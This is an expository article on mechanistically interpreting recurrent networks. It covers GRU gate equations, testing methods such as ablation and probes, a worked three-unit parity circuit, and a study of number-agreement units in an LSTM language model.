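# Mapping the full algorithm of a small recurrent network, from one identified hidden unit to a complete circuit diagram

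## What a GRU computes and what a complete circuit diagram must explain

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a vector of numbers, called its hidden state, from each step to the next. Each number in the vector is a hidden unit. At every step, the network uses the same weights to combine the old hidden state with the current input, such as a word or a digit, into a new hidden state. Another set of weights, the readout, turns the hidden state into an output. When the output is a choice among symbols, the readout computes a score for each symbol as a weighted sum of the hidden units, and a softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

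In a recurrent network, an early input can affect a later step's output only through the hidden units, so they are the natural place to look for the algorithm that a trained network runs. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to recover such algorithms. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and testing the proposals. In a small recurrent network, a researcher may soon find one hidden unit with a recognisable job, such as one that goes high once a certain token has appeared. A complete circuit diagram must also explain the role of every other hidden unit or group of units and the purpose of every important connection, and together these explanations must specify an algorithm.

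### The equations of a gated recurrent unit

Recurrent networks differ in the rule that produces the new hidden state. The simplest rule takes a weighted sum of the input and the old hidden state and passes it through the function tanh, which maps any number to a value between -1 and 1. *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) points out that this rule replaces the content of every unit at every step. This makes it hard to preserve a value for many steps. The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, adds a way to leave a unit's value unchanged. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the GRU as a simpler relative of the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, an older gated design with a separate memory cell.

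Each hidden unit in a GRU has two gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other numbers. One step of the network consists of four calculations:

```
update gate:   z_t = σ(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)
reset gate:    r_t = σ(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)
candidate:     c_t = tanh(W x_t + U (r_t ⊙ h_{t-1}) + b)
new state:     h_t = z_t ⊙ h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) ⊙ c_t
```

Here x_t is the input at step t and h_{t-1} is the old hidden state. The W matrices hold the weights from the input, the U matrices hold the weights from the old hidden state (the recurrent connections), and the b vectors are constants called biases. The function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^-a) turns any number into a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplication unit by unit.

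The last line mixes each unit's old value with its candidate value. An update gate near 1 keeps the old value, and one near 0 replaces it. The result is a weighted average, and tanh keeps the candidate between -1 and 1, so a hidden unit that starts in that range stays there. The update gate also sets how long a value lasts. If a unit's gate stays at 0.9, about 35% of the original value remains after 10 steps, and at 0.99 about 37% remains after 100. Jordan, Sokół and Park (2019), in *Gated recurrent units viewed through the lens of continuous time dynamical systems*, treat the update gate as an adjustable time constant and note that storage can be nearly perfect but not exact, because σ never reaches 1.

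The reset gate acts earlier, inside the candidate. When all the reset gates are near 0, the old hidden state drops out and the candidate depends only on the current input, as if the sequence had just begun. Cho and colleagues expected units that track short-term dependencies to have frequently active reset gates, and units that track long-term ones to have mostly active update gates. A researcher can therefore use average gate activity for a rough first sorting of the units, but it doesn't show what a unit stores.

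A numerical example shows how the parts work together in a single step. The network has two hidden units, A and B, with old values of 0.8 and -0.5, and the current input is 1. The network computes the new value of A in four stages.

1. The update gate of A has weight 1 from the input, 0 from A and 4 from B, with a bias of -1. The sum is 1 + 0 - 2 - 1 = -2, and σ(-2) is 0.12.
2. The reset gates come from sums of the same kind. Suppose that they are 0.5 for A and 0.9 for B.
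3. The candidate for A has weight 0.3 from the input, 1 from A and 2 from B, with no bias. The sum is 0.3 + (1 × 0.5 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.9 × -0.5) = -0.2, and tanh(-0.2) is about -0.20.
4. The new value of A is (0.12 × 0.8) + (0.88 × -0.20), or about -0.08.

Unit A held 0.8 and has now lost it. In this case, whether A keeps its value depends on the sign of B. If B had been 0.5 instead of -0.5, with the reset gates unchanged, A's update gate would have been 0.88 and its candidate 0.92, so A would have ended the step at 0.81.

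### Three routes from one unit to another

One hidden unit can influence another through the update gate, the reset gate or the candidate. Each route has its own weight matrix (U_z, U_r and U), with an entry for every ordered pair of units, including each unit paired with itself. A GRU with d hidden units therefore has 3d² recurrent connections. With 16 units, that is 768, not counting the input weights, the biases and the readout. The documentation for PyTorch's *GRU* gives the same count, listing the recurrent weights as an array with 3d rows and d columns.

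A weight into the update gate affects when a unit changes, while a weight into the candidate affects what it changes to. A weight into the reset gate acts less directly. In the equations above, the reset gate of A scales the old value of A wherever that value enters a candidate, so a connection from B to the reset gate of A changes how strongly A acts on every unit in the network. A usable diagram has to mark whether a connection goes into the update gate, the reset gate or the candidate, because a plain arrow from B to A would not show these differences.

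A complete diagram also has to state the conditions under which each connection matters, because the effects of separate routes do not simply add. In the example, moving B from -0.5 to 0.5 raises the new value of A by 0.89. If the change in B reached only the update gate of A, the rise would be 0.76, and if it reached only the candidate, the rise would be 0.99. Together these are almost twice the true effect, since the update gate multiplies the candidate and can cancel most of its contribution. For the same reason, a large weight into the candidate may do almost nothing at steps where the update gate stays near 1. The largest weights are a reasonable place to start, but their effect depends on the gate values at each step.

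### Two conventions that change how a diagram reads

Published GRU equations differ in two places, and a reader who overlooks either will draw a wrong diagram.

Papers differ on the direction of the update gate. Cho and colleagues multiply the old value by z, as in the equations above, whereas Chung and colleagues multiply the old value by 1 - z and the candidate by z. The networks are equally capable because σ(-a) equals 1 - σ(a), so reversing the sign of every weight and bias into the gate turns one form into the other. But a strong positive weight into z means "keep the stored value" under the first convention and "overwrite it" under the second.

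The difference in where the reset gate acts is harder to spot. In the equations above, the gate scales each sending unit before the weight matrix U is applied, so the connection from B to A has an effective strength of U_AB × r_B, where U_AB is the weight from B to A. PyTorch applies the matrix first and then scales the total arriving at the receiving unit, which gives r_A × U_AB. A high reset gate on a storage unit therefore makes its content available to the other units in the equations above, whereas in PyTorch it lets the rest of the network influence the storage unit's own candidate. PyTorch also includes a bias in the gated total, so closing the gate removes the bias too.

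The word "original" doesn't distinguish the two forms. PyTorch applies it to the sending form and states that it departed from that form for efficiency. Keras, another software library, offers both forms and applies "original" to the receiving form. Each label has some basis in the 2014 paper by Cho and colleagues, where the main equations and the decoder scale the receiving unit's total, while the encoder in the appendix scales the sending units. Chung and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that the two forms performed equally well, so a researcher can't tell from good performance on a task which form a network uses and has to check the code. The table also covers *Exposing the Functionalities of Neurons for Gated Recurrent Unit Based Sequence-to-Sequence Model* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2023), which analyses a trained GRU unit by unit.

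| Equations | Update gate near 1 | Reset gate scales |
|---|---|---|
| Cho and colleagues, main text | keeps old value | receiving unit's total |
| Cho and colleagues, appendix encoder | keeps old value | sending units |
| Chung and colleagues | replaces old value | sending units |
| Jordan and colleagues | keeps old value | sending units |
| Lee and colleagues | keeps old value | sending units |
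| PyTorch | keeps old value | receiving unit's total |

From here on, z near 1 keeps the old value and r scales the sending unit, unless the text states otherwise.

### Ways to test what a unit does

Weights and gate values suggest what units do. Most of the evidence for or against these hypotheses comes from four techniques, some of which support stronger conclusions than others.

**Ablation** overwrites a unit with a value that carries no information about the current input and measures how much the output degrades. Zero ablation inserts 0, mean ablation inserts the unit's average over many inputs, and resample ablation inserts its value from another input picked at random. A large degradation shows that the output depended on the unit, but not what the unit represented.

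The size of the drop also needs careful interpretation, because ablation can do damage in two ways. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls them deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information that later calculations needed. Spoofing inserts false information, so that the network treats the input as a different one or enters a state that never arose in training. Zero ablation clearly risks spoofing in a GRU. If a unit counts steps by rising from -0.9 to 0.9, setting it to 0 moves the count to the halfway mark instead of removing it. Li and Janson measured the problem in GPT-2 small, a transformer language model, by searching for the constant that did the least damage when it replaced a component. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1% of the loss caused by zero ablation, 33.0% of that caused by mean ablation and 17.7% of that caused by resampling.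 Most of the loss measured under the standard methods therefore came from spoofing. The proportions may well differ in GRUs, but there is no reason to think GRUs are exempt.

An ablation that has no effect is also weak evidence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence that introduces Mary and John and then has John give something away, so that the right next word is "Mary". Some attention heads (components that move information between positions in a text) took over copying the right name only after the researchers had disabled the heads that normally did it. Ablating such a backup head alone could suggest that it has no part in the task.

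**An interchange intervention** copies the value of one or more units from one run of the network into another. Researchers must use their hypothesis to predict the new output in advance. For example, if a unit stores the first token, then copying its value from a run that began with 7 into a run that began with 3 should make the network answer as if the first token had been 7. Success is good evidence that the value carries the proposed information and that the network uses it, at least for the pairs of runs tested. It does not rule out a second copy elsewhere, and a failure may only mean that the copied value was inconsistent with the values of the unchanged units. Wang and colleagues used a similar method, path patching, which replaces a component's values with those from another input, but only along chosen connections. This is useful in a GRU, where a researcher may want to change what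 B sends to A's update gate without changing B's effect on A's candidate.

**A probe** is a separate classifier that a researcher trains to recover some quantity, such as the identity of a stored token, from the hidden state. High accuracy shows that the hidden state contains the information, but not that the network uses it, because the classifier has its own weights and may rely on a pattern that the readout ignores. Lee and colleagues made this point about their own method and used successful classifiers only to find candidates for further tests.

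**Integrated gradients** score how much each unit contributes to a chosen output, F, such as the probability of one token. The method moves the hidden state in a straight line from a baseline state x′ to the actual state x and accumulates the sensitivity of the output to each unit along the way:

```
score_i = (x_i - x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x' + α(x - x')) / ∂x_i dα
```

The scores of all units add up to F(x) - F(x′), which makes them useful for ranking, and Lee and colleagues used them to discard units that a classifier had selected but that mattered little to the output. However, the ranking changes with the baseline, and the straight line may cross hidden states that the network never reaches. Li and Janson object that gradient measures in general are local and can misrepresent a component's overall importance in a strongly nonlinear model. A high score is therefore a good reason to test a unit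 by intervention, but it can't replace that test.

### Faithful, complete and minimal

These techniques test parts of a diagram. To judge a whole diagram, Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria, which *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still applies to transformers. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full network's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. It is complete if it includes everything the network uses for the task, and minimal if it includes nothing irrelevant.

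A faithful circuit diagram can still be incomplete or contain unnecessary parts. Suppose that units A and B both store the same token, that the readout adds them together, and that either one is sufficient for the right answer. A third unit, C, has no effect. A diagram with A alone is faithful, since the network still answers correctly with B and C disabled. It is also incomplete, but a researcher would discover this only by ablating A and finding the answers still correct. A diagram with A, B and C is faithful and complete but not minimal. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) gives a definition that covers such backups: a parameter is relevant if there is some ablated version of the model in which changing it alters the behaviour. B is relevant because changing it alters the answers once A is ablated. This definition is hard to check because the number of possible ablations doubles with every added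 part. For practical use, the same paper suggests two weaker requirements, that the circuit should be sufficient to produce the behaviour and that removing it should remove the behaviour.

As Wang and colleagues defined them, all three criteria concern which parts belong to a circuit, not whether the parts are labeled correctly. In a transformer with thousands of components, choosing the right few is a large share of the work. It may be a small share in a GRU with 16 hidden units, because all 16 could be relevant, and the full network is trivially a faithful and complete circuit for itself. Most of the work would then be describing the units. A diagram has to be accurate about what each unit stores, when it changes and which units act on it, and simple enough for a person to follow the algorithm.

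### What one meaningful unit leaves unexplained

Much of what a GRU can compute comes from the connections between its units. Jordan and colleagues examined a GRU with one hidden unit, no input and time treated as continuous, and found only three patterns of behaviour. The unit settles at a single value, settles at a single value but can stall at an intermediate point on the way, or settles at one of two values depending on where it started. It can therefore store at most one bit indefinitely. With two units, they observed steady oscillations and as many as 11 resting points, five of which could serve as discrete memory states.

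Suppose a researcher has identified one unit in a 16-unit GRU and explained every recurrent connection that starts or ends there. The unit has 48 incoming and 48 outgoing connections, but its three connections to itself appear in both counts, so the researcher has explained 93 of the network's 768 recurrent connections, or about 12%. The other 675 are among units whose roles are still unknown.

Those connections may hold most of the algorithm. If the known unit goes high after a certain token and stays high, some combination of input and hidden units must open its update gate at that moment and close it afterwards. Other units may determine how long the value has to last. The readout may use the unit directly, or the unit may only set the gates of another unit that the readout uses. A probe would perform equally well in all of these cases.

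A researcher also cannot assume that the remaining roles belong to single units. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that individual units in many networks respond to several unrelated features. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes a 64-unit GRU that stores the items of a sequence in the same units at different magnitudes.

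## A three-unit GRU traced by hand, from one unit to the full diagram

A tracing procedure is easiest to learn on a network whose algorithm is already known. The GRU below is a constructed example, with weights set by hand so that its three hidden units solve a small task. It reads a sequence of the symbols A, B, 0 and 1, and reports whether the number of 1s between an opening A and a closing B is odd or even. Here A and B are symbols, not hidden units as in the earlier numerical example.

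```
unit 1:   z1 = σ(10 - 20·xA - 20·xB)             c1 = tanh(3·xA - 3·xB)
unit 2:   z2 = σ(30 - 20·x1 - 20·h1 - 60·xA)     c2 = tanh(-3·h2 + 6·xA)
unit 3:   z3 = σ(-10)                            c3 = tanh(3·x1 - 3·x0)
readout:  score for "even" = h2,  score for "odd" = -h2
```

The input xA is 1 when the current symbol is A and 0 otherwise, and xB, x1 and x0 work the same way for the other symbols. On the right-hand side, h1 and h2 are the old values of units 1 and 2. All states start at 0. Every reset gate stays at 1, so it has no effect.

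The table follows the network through the sequence A 1 0 1 1 B 1.

| Step | Symbol | z1 | z2 | h1 | h2 | h3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.995 | -0.995 | 0.995 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | -0.995 | -0.995 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.995 | -0.995 | 0.995 |
| 6 | B | 0.000 | 1.000 | -0.995 | -0.995 | 0.000 |
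| 7 | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | -0.995 | -0.995 | 0.995 |

There are three 1s between A and B, so the right answer is "odd", and the network gives it because h2 ends below 0.

### From the readout to unit 2

The trace starts at the readout, because a unit can matter only if it has a path to the output. Only unit 2 has a nonzero readout weight. In the table, h2 is positive after A, changes sign at each 1 before B, and keeps its sign after that. This suggests that unit 2 stores the parity of the count, positive for even and negative for odd.

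An interchange intervention can test whether unit 2 stores parity. The first three symbols of the run A 1 0 1 1 B 1 contain one 1, and h2 is -0.995 after them. A second run begins A 1 1, which contains two 1s, and its h2 is 0.995 at the same point. If unit 2 stores parity, copying the second value into the first run there should make the final answer "even", because the two remaining 1s before B flip the sign twice. After the copy, h2 does end at 0.995.

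The next step is to find what controls unit 2. Only two of the 27 recurrent weights in this three-unit GRU are nonzero: -20 from unit 1 to the update gate of unit 2, and -3 from unit 2 to its own candidate. Trained networks are rarely this sparse, though some come close. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) examined plain recurrent networks, not GRUs, and found weights clearly different from 0 only around the few active units. In a network trained to add numbers in base 4, only one hidden unit fed back into the recurrent layer.

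### Reading the gate and the candidate separately

Unit 2's candidate is tanh(-3·h2 + 6·xA). When the symbol is not A, the candidate is close to the opposite of the stored value, so using it would flip that value, including when the symbol is 0 or B. When the symbol is A, the 6 outweighs -3·h2 for any stored value, and the candidate is close to +1, which means "even".

The update gate determines whether the proposed flip happens. The next table gives the sum inside σ for each case, with h1 rounded to 1, 0 or -1.

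| Value of unit 1 | Symbol 1 | Symbol 0 or B | Symbol A |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (after A) | -10, replace | 10, keep | -50, replace |
| -1 (after B) | 30, keep | 50, keep | -10, replace |
| 0 (before any A or B) | 10, keep | 30, keep | -30, replace |

Apart from the restart at A, the gate lets a new value in only when the symbol is 1 and unit 1 is near +1. The connection from unit 1 therefore affects whether unit 2 can flip, but not the value it flips to.

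This reading leads to three predictions about unit 1 at the last step of the run A 1 0 1 1 B 1, where h1 is -0.995. A run that begins A 1 0 1 1 0 has no B, so its h1 is still 0.995 after six symbols.

1. Copying 0.995 into unit 1 just before the last symbol should make the final 1 count and change the answer to "even". The gate's sum falls from 29.9 to -9.9, and h2 ends at 0.995.
2. If the last symbol is 0 instead of 1, the same copy should leave the answer at "odd". The gate's sum is 10.1, and h2 ends at -0.995.
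3. If the researcher holds the update gate of unit 2 at the values recorded in the original run, no change to unit 1 should affect the output at all. The result is an h2 that matches the original at every step.

Only the third prediction shows that unit 1 has no other route to the output. The first two would also succeed if unit 1 had a second, weaker connection elsewhere.

### Tracing unit 1 back to the input

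Unit 1 receives no recurrent connections, so this branch of the trace ends at the input. Its update gate opens only at A and B, where its candidate is about +1 and -1 respectively. The unit records whether the current position is inside or outside the counted stretch.

The switch decays slowly. At every digit, the update gate is σ(10), or 0.99995, and the candidate is 0, so h1 loses about 0.0045% of its value. It falls from 0.99501 after the opening A to 0.99483 four digits later. The loss is harmless in a short sequence, but after about 15,000 digits h1 falls to 0.5, where the gate of unit 2 is exactly half open at a 1. From then on, each flip should leave a weaker value in unit 2 than the last, and in a long run of 1s the parity signal should fade towards 0.

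A diagram that treats every gate as fully open or fully closed would describe the algorithm correctly but miss this limit. *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata* (Merrill, 2019) gives a formal basis for the simplification. Merrill multiplies all of a network's weights by an ever larger number, so that the gates approach exactly 0 or 1, and shows that a GRU simplified this way has the power of a finite automaton, a machine that moves among a fixed number of states as it reads symbols. He also warns that trained networks can learn strategies that this simplification rules out. Rounding is safe in the three-unit network because the gates are so close to 0 and 1, but in a trained GRU a researcher has to check the gate values first.

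### Accounting for unit 3

Unit 3 has an update gate of σ(-10), or 0.00005, so it replaces its value at every step. Its candidate is about +1 for the symbol 1, about -1 for 0, and exactly 0 for A or B, so the unit stores the last digit for one step.

No weight leads from unit 3 to another unit or to the readout, so overwriting it with any value should have no effect. Setting h3 to 0, +1 or -1 throughout the run does leave h2 unchanged at every step. A minimal circuit for the task would omit unit 3, but the complete diagram has to list it as unused so that readers know the researcher examined it and didn't overlook it.

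### A probe finds the last digit in a unit that the output ignores

Unit 3 is easy to misread. A probe that answers "1" when h3 is above 0 and "0" when h3 is below 0 is right for every digit in any run, including the five in the example. A probe that reads parity from h2 is just as accurate, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal that unit 2 determines the output and unit 3 has no effect on it.

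The update gate of unit 2 gets the current symbol directly from the input rather than from unit 3. A researcher could wrongly infer that unit 3 feeds the counter, because the network counts 1s and unit 3 records them.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later calculation uses. Unit 3 is an extreme case, because nothing ever uses its value.

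The same gap appears in larger networks that are not GRUs. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could accurately read the count from the parts of the representation that corresponded to the objects, but those parts had no causal influence on the answer. In the middle layers, the corresponding parts did influence the answer, although a probe could barely read the count from them. A weak probe result is therefore not a good reason to drop a unit from the diagram.

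*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) separated the two properties by intervention. It split a language model's internal state into features and ranked them twice, by how strongly a probe relied on them and by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Ablating features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer much more often than ablating the same number of features that only the probe relied on.

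### The ablation value changes the error

Ablating unit 1 confirms that it matters, but the resulting errors depend on the replacement value. The table shows the final value of h2 for three strings with unit 1 intact and with it held at 0, +1 or 0.426, its mean over the seven steps of the example run.

| String | Right answer | Intact | Unit 1 at 0 | Unit 1 at +1 | Unit 1 at 0.426 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
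| A 1 B | odd | -0.995 | 1.000 | -0.995 | 0.628 |
| A 1 1 B 1 | even | 0.995 | 1.000 | -0.995 | 0.128 |
| A 1 0 1 1 B 1 | odd | -0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.036 |

With unit 1 set to 0, the gate of unit 2 never opens for a 1, so the network always outputs "even" and fails on every odd count. With unit 1 set to +1, the gate opens for every 1, including those after B, so the network fails exactly when an odd number of 1s follows B. Setting unit 1 to its mean value holds the gate partly open, at 0.19 on a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (open), which never happens in the intact network. Each 1 then weakens the stored parity without reversing it.

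A researcher who looked only at accuracy could miss these differences. If the digits are random and at least one falls on each side of B, setting unit 1 to 0 and setting it to +1 both reduce accuracy from 100% to 50%. The drop from setting it to 0 could, on its own, suggest that unit 1 does the counting. The researcher needs both error patterns to see that unit 1 decides which digits count.

The test strings matter as much as the replacement value. If every string begins with A and ends with B, holding unit 1 at +1 causes no errors, while holding it at 0 makes the network report every odd count as "even". Li and Janson prove that no input-independent replacement can do less damage than the best constant, and they attribute any damage beyond that to spoofing. For these strings, the best constant would give unit 1 an importance of almost zero. That is correct, because unit 1 is always near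 +1 when a digit arrives, but it is a poor reason to leave the unit out of the diagram, since strings with digits after B reveal its function.

Research on transformers gives mixed evidence on how much the choice of ablation value matters. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) found that mean ablation barely distinguished two groups of attention heads, since removing either group lowered performance from about 60 to about 50. It therefore used zero ablation, and treated a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads when they are switched off completely. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) repeated its zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation and reached the same conclusions. Trying several values is easy in a small GRU, and the pattern of errors under each one is worth recording.

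### Candidate weights alone hide unit 1

Many diagrams of recurrent networks show a single matrix of connections between units. For a GRU, the obvious choice is the candidate matrix U, since it corresponds to the only recurrent matrix in a plain network. In this example, U has one nonzero entry, the -3 from unit 2 to itself. A diagram drawn from U would show unit 2 reversing its own sign and leave units 1 and 3 disconnected.

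Such a diagram implies that unit 2 flips at every symbol after A and so tracks whether the number of symbols is odd or even. For the example run, the diagram predicts the signs -, +, -, +, -, + after A, but the actual signs are -, -, +, -, -, -. It is right at two of the six steps and wrong at the last. It would still give the right final answer for the shorter string A 1 0 1 1 B, which has five symbols after A and three 1s, so testing that string alone would not expose the error.

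The same thing can happen in trained GRUs. In *Analyzing GRU Training Dynamics on the Adding Problem*, Simonetti (2025) trained a GRU with one hidden unit to read four numbers and output the sum of the two that were marked. The mark acted mainly through the update gate, where its weight was -3.02, compared with -0.42 for the number itself. The gate's value was at least 0.825 for unmarked numbers and at most 0.166 for marked ones.

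### Other hand-set networks

Simonetti also tried to set the weights of a one-unit GRU by hand so that it would add any quantity of marked numbers. He gave up and mistakenly argued that the task was impossible because the unit would have to store the position in the list and the number of marks as well as the running sum. The answer depends only on the sum. Henaff, Szlam and LeCun (2016), in *Recurrent Orthogonal Networks and Long-Memory Tasks*, had already given a one-unit solution for a simpler kind of recurrent network. At each step, the network adds max(0, number + mark - 1) to the unit, which equals the number if the mark is 1 and 0 if the mark is 0.

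A GRU cannot do this exactly, because its hidden units stay between -1 and 1, but it can come very close by working with small values, for which tanh(a) is almost equal to a. One solution uses an update gate of σ(10 - 10·mark), a candidate of tanh(h + 0.01·number) and an output of 200·h. At a marked number, the gate is 0.5, so the new state is halfway between h and h + 0.01·number, a gain of 0.005 times the number. At an unmarked number, the gate is almost 1, so the state barely changes. For Simonetti's test sequence of 0.12, 0.37, 0.12 and 0.21, with the second and fourth numbers marked, the output is 0.580, which matches the correct sum.

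A researcher can't deduce a circuit from the task alone, because different circuits can solve the same task. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (Korsky and Berwick, 2019) proves that a GRU can imitate any finite automaton, assuming finite-precision versions of σ and tanh. The construction in the proof needs one hidden unit for each state-symbol pair. The parity task needs four states (inside or outside, combined with odd or even) and has four symbols, so this construction would produce a GRU with 16 units rather than three.

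That network would give the same answers as the three-unit one, but its diagram would be almost completely different. All its update gates would stay at 0.5, so none of them would act as a switch. The current symbol would act through the reset gates, which take the values 0.4 and 0.8, and the candidate weights would come from solving a system of linear equations. Each state would be a block of four units at 0.25, so no single unit would represent "inside" or parity.

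### The finished diagram

In the diagram of the three-unit network, each arrow is labelled with the route that it takes.

```
A, B ──gate and candidate──> UNIT 1: inside (+1) or outside (-1)
                                │
                                │ update gate (-20): permits a flip
                                ▼
1 ─────update gate (-20)───> UNIT 2: even (+1) or odd (-1) ───> readout
A ─────gate and candidate──> UNIT 2: restart at even
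UNIT 2 ──candidate (-3)────> UNIT 2: propose the opposite parity

0, 1 ──candidate───────────> UNIT 3: last digit ───> no connection
```

The diagram is equivalent to the short program below. The table of gate sums is stronger evidence for this than a set of successful test strings, because it covers every combination of symbol and unit 1 value that can arise in the rounded network. The equivalence holds for stretches of up to about 15,000 digits between A and B. Before the first A, unit 2 is 0 and the network produces no answer.

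```
inside = false
parity = none

for each symbol:
    if symbol is A:
        inside = true             # unit 1
        parity = even             # unit 2
    else if symbol is B:
        inside = false            # unit 1
    else if symbol is 1 and inside:
        parity = opposite parity  # unit 2, with unit 1 acting on its gate

report parity                     # readout; unit 3 plays no part
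```

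## From two number units to the units that control them in an LSTM language model

In the three-unit GRU, unit 2 stored a value and unit 1 controlled when that value could change. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) found a similar arrangement in an LSTM with 1,300 hidden units. They began with two units whose ablation did far more damage than that of any other, then searched for the units that controlled them. Other researchers had trained the network on Wikipedia text to predict the next word, with no special training in grammar. It has two layers of 650 hidden units, with the first feeding into the second, and its readout scores 50,000 words.

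### Agreement across an intervening noun

An English verb takes one form after a singular subject ("the boy greets") and another after a plural one ("the boys greet"). In "the boy near the cars greets", a plural noun comes between the subject and the verb. Researchers call this noun an attractor because it can lead both people and networks to choose the wrong verb form. A network that relied on the most recent noun would choose "greet". To choose "greets", it has to store the subject's number for several words and keep "cars" from overwriting it.

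Lakretz and colleagues generated sentences from seven templates, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, and added a test set drawn from real text. Just before the verb, they compared the network's probabilities for the two verb forms. They counted an answer as right if the correct form had the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

### How an LSTM unit differs from a GRU unit

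An LSTM keeps two numbers for every hidden unit, a cell value C that serves as the unit's memory and a hidden value h that goes to the other units and the readout.

```
cell value:     C_t = f_t ⊙ C_{t-1} + i_t ⊙ c_t
hidden value:   h_t = o_t ⊙ tanh(C_t)
```

The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value the unit keeps (despite the gate's name, a value near 1 means "keep"). The input gate i sets how much of the candidate c enters, and the output gate o sets how much of the stored value the rest of the network can use. A GRU uses one gate for both keeping and writing, but an LSTM unit can keep all of its old value and still add to it, so its cell value can go beyond -1 or 1. The output gate can also block a stored value until it is needed, whereas the readout of a GRU always receives the stored value.

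### Two units stand out from 1,300

To find a first unit, Lakretz and colleagues set one hidden unit to 0, ran all the agreement tests, restored the unit and moved on to the next. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for selected sentence types. A dash marks a loss of less than 10%.

| Sentence type | Intact | Unit 776 at 0 | Unit 988 at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy greets | 100 | – | – |
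| The boys greet | 100 | – | – |
| The boy openly and deliberately greets | 98.7 | – | 82 |
| The boys openly and deliberately greet | 99.3 | 79.2 | – |
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| The boy near the cars kindly greets | 91.2 | – | 54.0 |
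| The boys near the car kindly greet | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
| Sentences from real text | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Units 776 and 988 were the only ones whose ablation consistently brought accuracy close to chance on the harder sentences, in which the two nouns differ in number. Ablating unit 776 greatly reduced accuracy only when the subject was plural, and ablating unit 988 did so only when it was singular, so Lakretz and colleagues named them the plural unit and the singular unit.

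The units that the sweep could find depended on the test sentences. On the real text, ablating the singular unit lowered accuracy by less than 10%, so a researcher using only that text would probably have found the plural unit and missed the singular one. The templates revealed the singular unit because they isolated the cases in which the network depends on it.

### Reading the number units' gates over time

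To find out how the two units worked, Lakretz and colleagues recorded each unit's gate and cell values at every word and compared them with the pattern that reliable storage would require. In "the boy near the cars greets", the singular unit should behave as follows.

1. At "boy", the forget gate closes and clears the old cell value, while the input gate opens and lets in a value that means "singular".
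2. From "near" to "cars", the input gate stays closed and the forget gate stays open, so "cars" cannot change the stored value.
3. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the readout receives the value.

Both units followed this pattern, with the plural unit responding to plural subjects instead. The only exception was that the input gate stayed slightly open for one word after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues suggest that this could help with compound nouns, where the second noun carries the number, but they did not test the idea.

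The readout weights were consistent with the gates. Both units store their number as a negative value, and the singular unit has more negative weights to singular verb forms than to plural ones. The product of two negative numbers is positive, so a stored "singular" raises the scores of singular verbs. The plural unit has the reverse pattern, with more negative weights to plural verb forms.

The gate pattern may also explain why each ablation affected only one kind of subject. If the singular unit's input gate stays closed for a plural subject, the unit's cell value is already near 0, so setting the unit to 0 changes little.

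### Finding the unit that controls the gates

The number units need a signal that marks when the subject arrives and when the verb is due. Lakretz and colleagues guessed that other units tracked sentence structure, and they looked for these units with a method that did not involve the number units.

Lakretz and colleagues trained a probe to predict syntactic depth, the number of phrases still open at each word, from all the hidden units. In "ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the depth climbs to 6 at "teachers" and falls to 2 at "are", once the long subject is complete. Depth tends to grow with position in a sentence, so a probe could score well by counting words. To prevent this, they selected 4,033 word positions from 1,303 sentences so that depth and position were uncorrelated. The probe still explained about 85% of the variation in depth.

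A few units had unusually large weights in the probe. To check whether the network used these units, the researchers ablated them together and compared the drop in accuracy with the drops from ablating 1,000 random groups of the same size. Ablating the high-weight units reduced accuracy significantly more on most sentence types with an attractor, but the difference for sentences like "the boys near the car greet" was just short of significance (p = 0.052).

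The researchers could interpret the activity of only one unit in the group, unit 1150. Its cell value rose from the subject to the main verb and dropped abruptly afterwards. This held when a relative clause put another verb between them, and even when two extra nouns and two extra verbs came between them. If the unit's value had dropped after the first verb following the subject, it would have dropped too early in these sentences.

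Finally, Lakretz and colleagues checked whether unit 1150 was connected to the number units in the right way. They multiplied each recurrent weight by the sending unit's highest activity, which gives the largest input that the connection delivers in practice. They then measured how many standard deviations the connections from unit 1150 lay from the average.

| Connection from unit 1150 | To plural unit 776 | To singular unit 988 |
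|---|---|---|
| Into the forget gate | +8.1 | +11.2 |
| Into the input gate | -16.2 | -7.2 |

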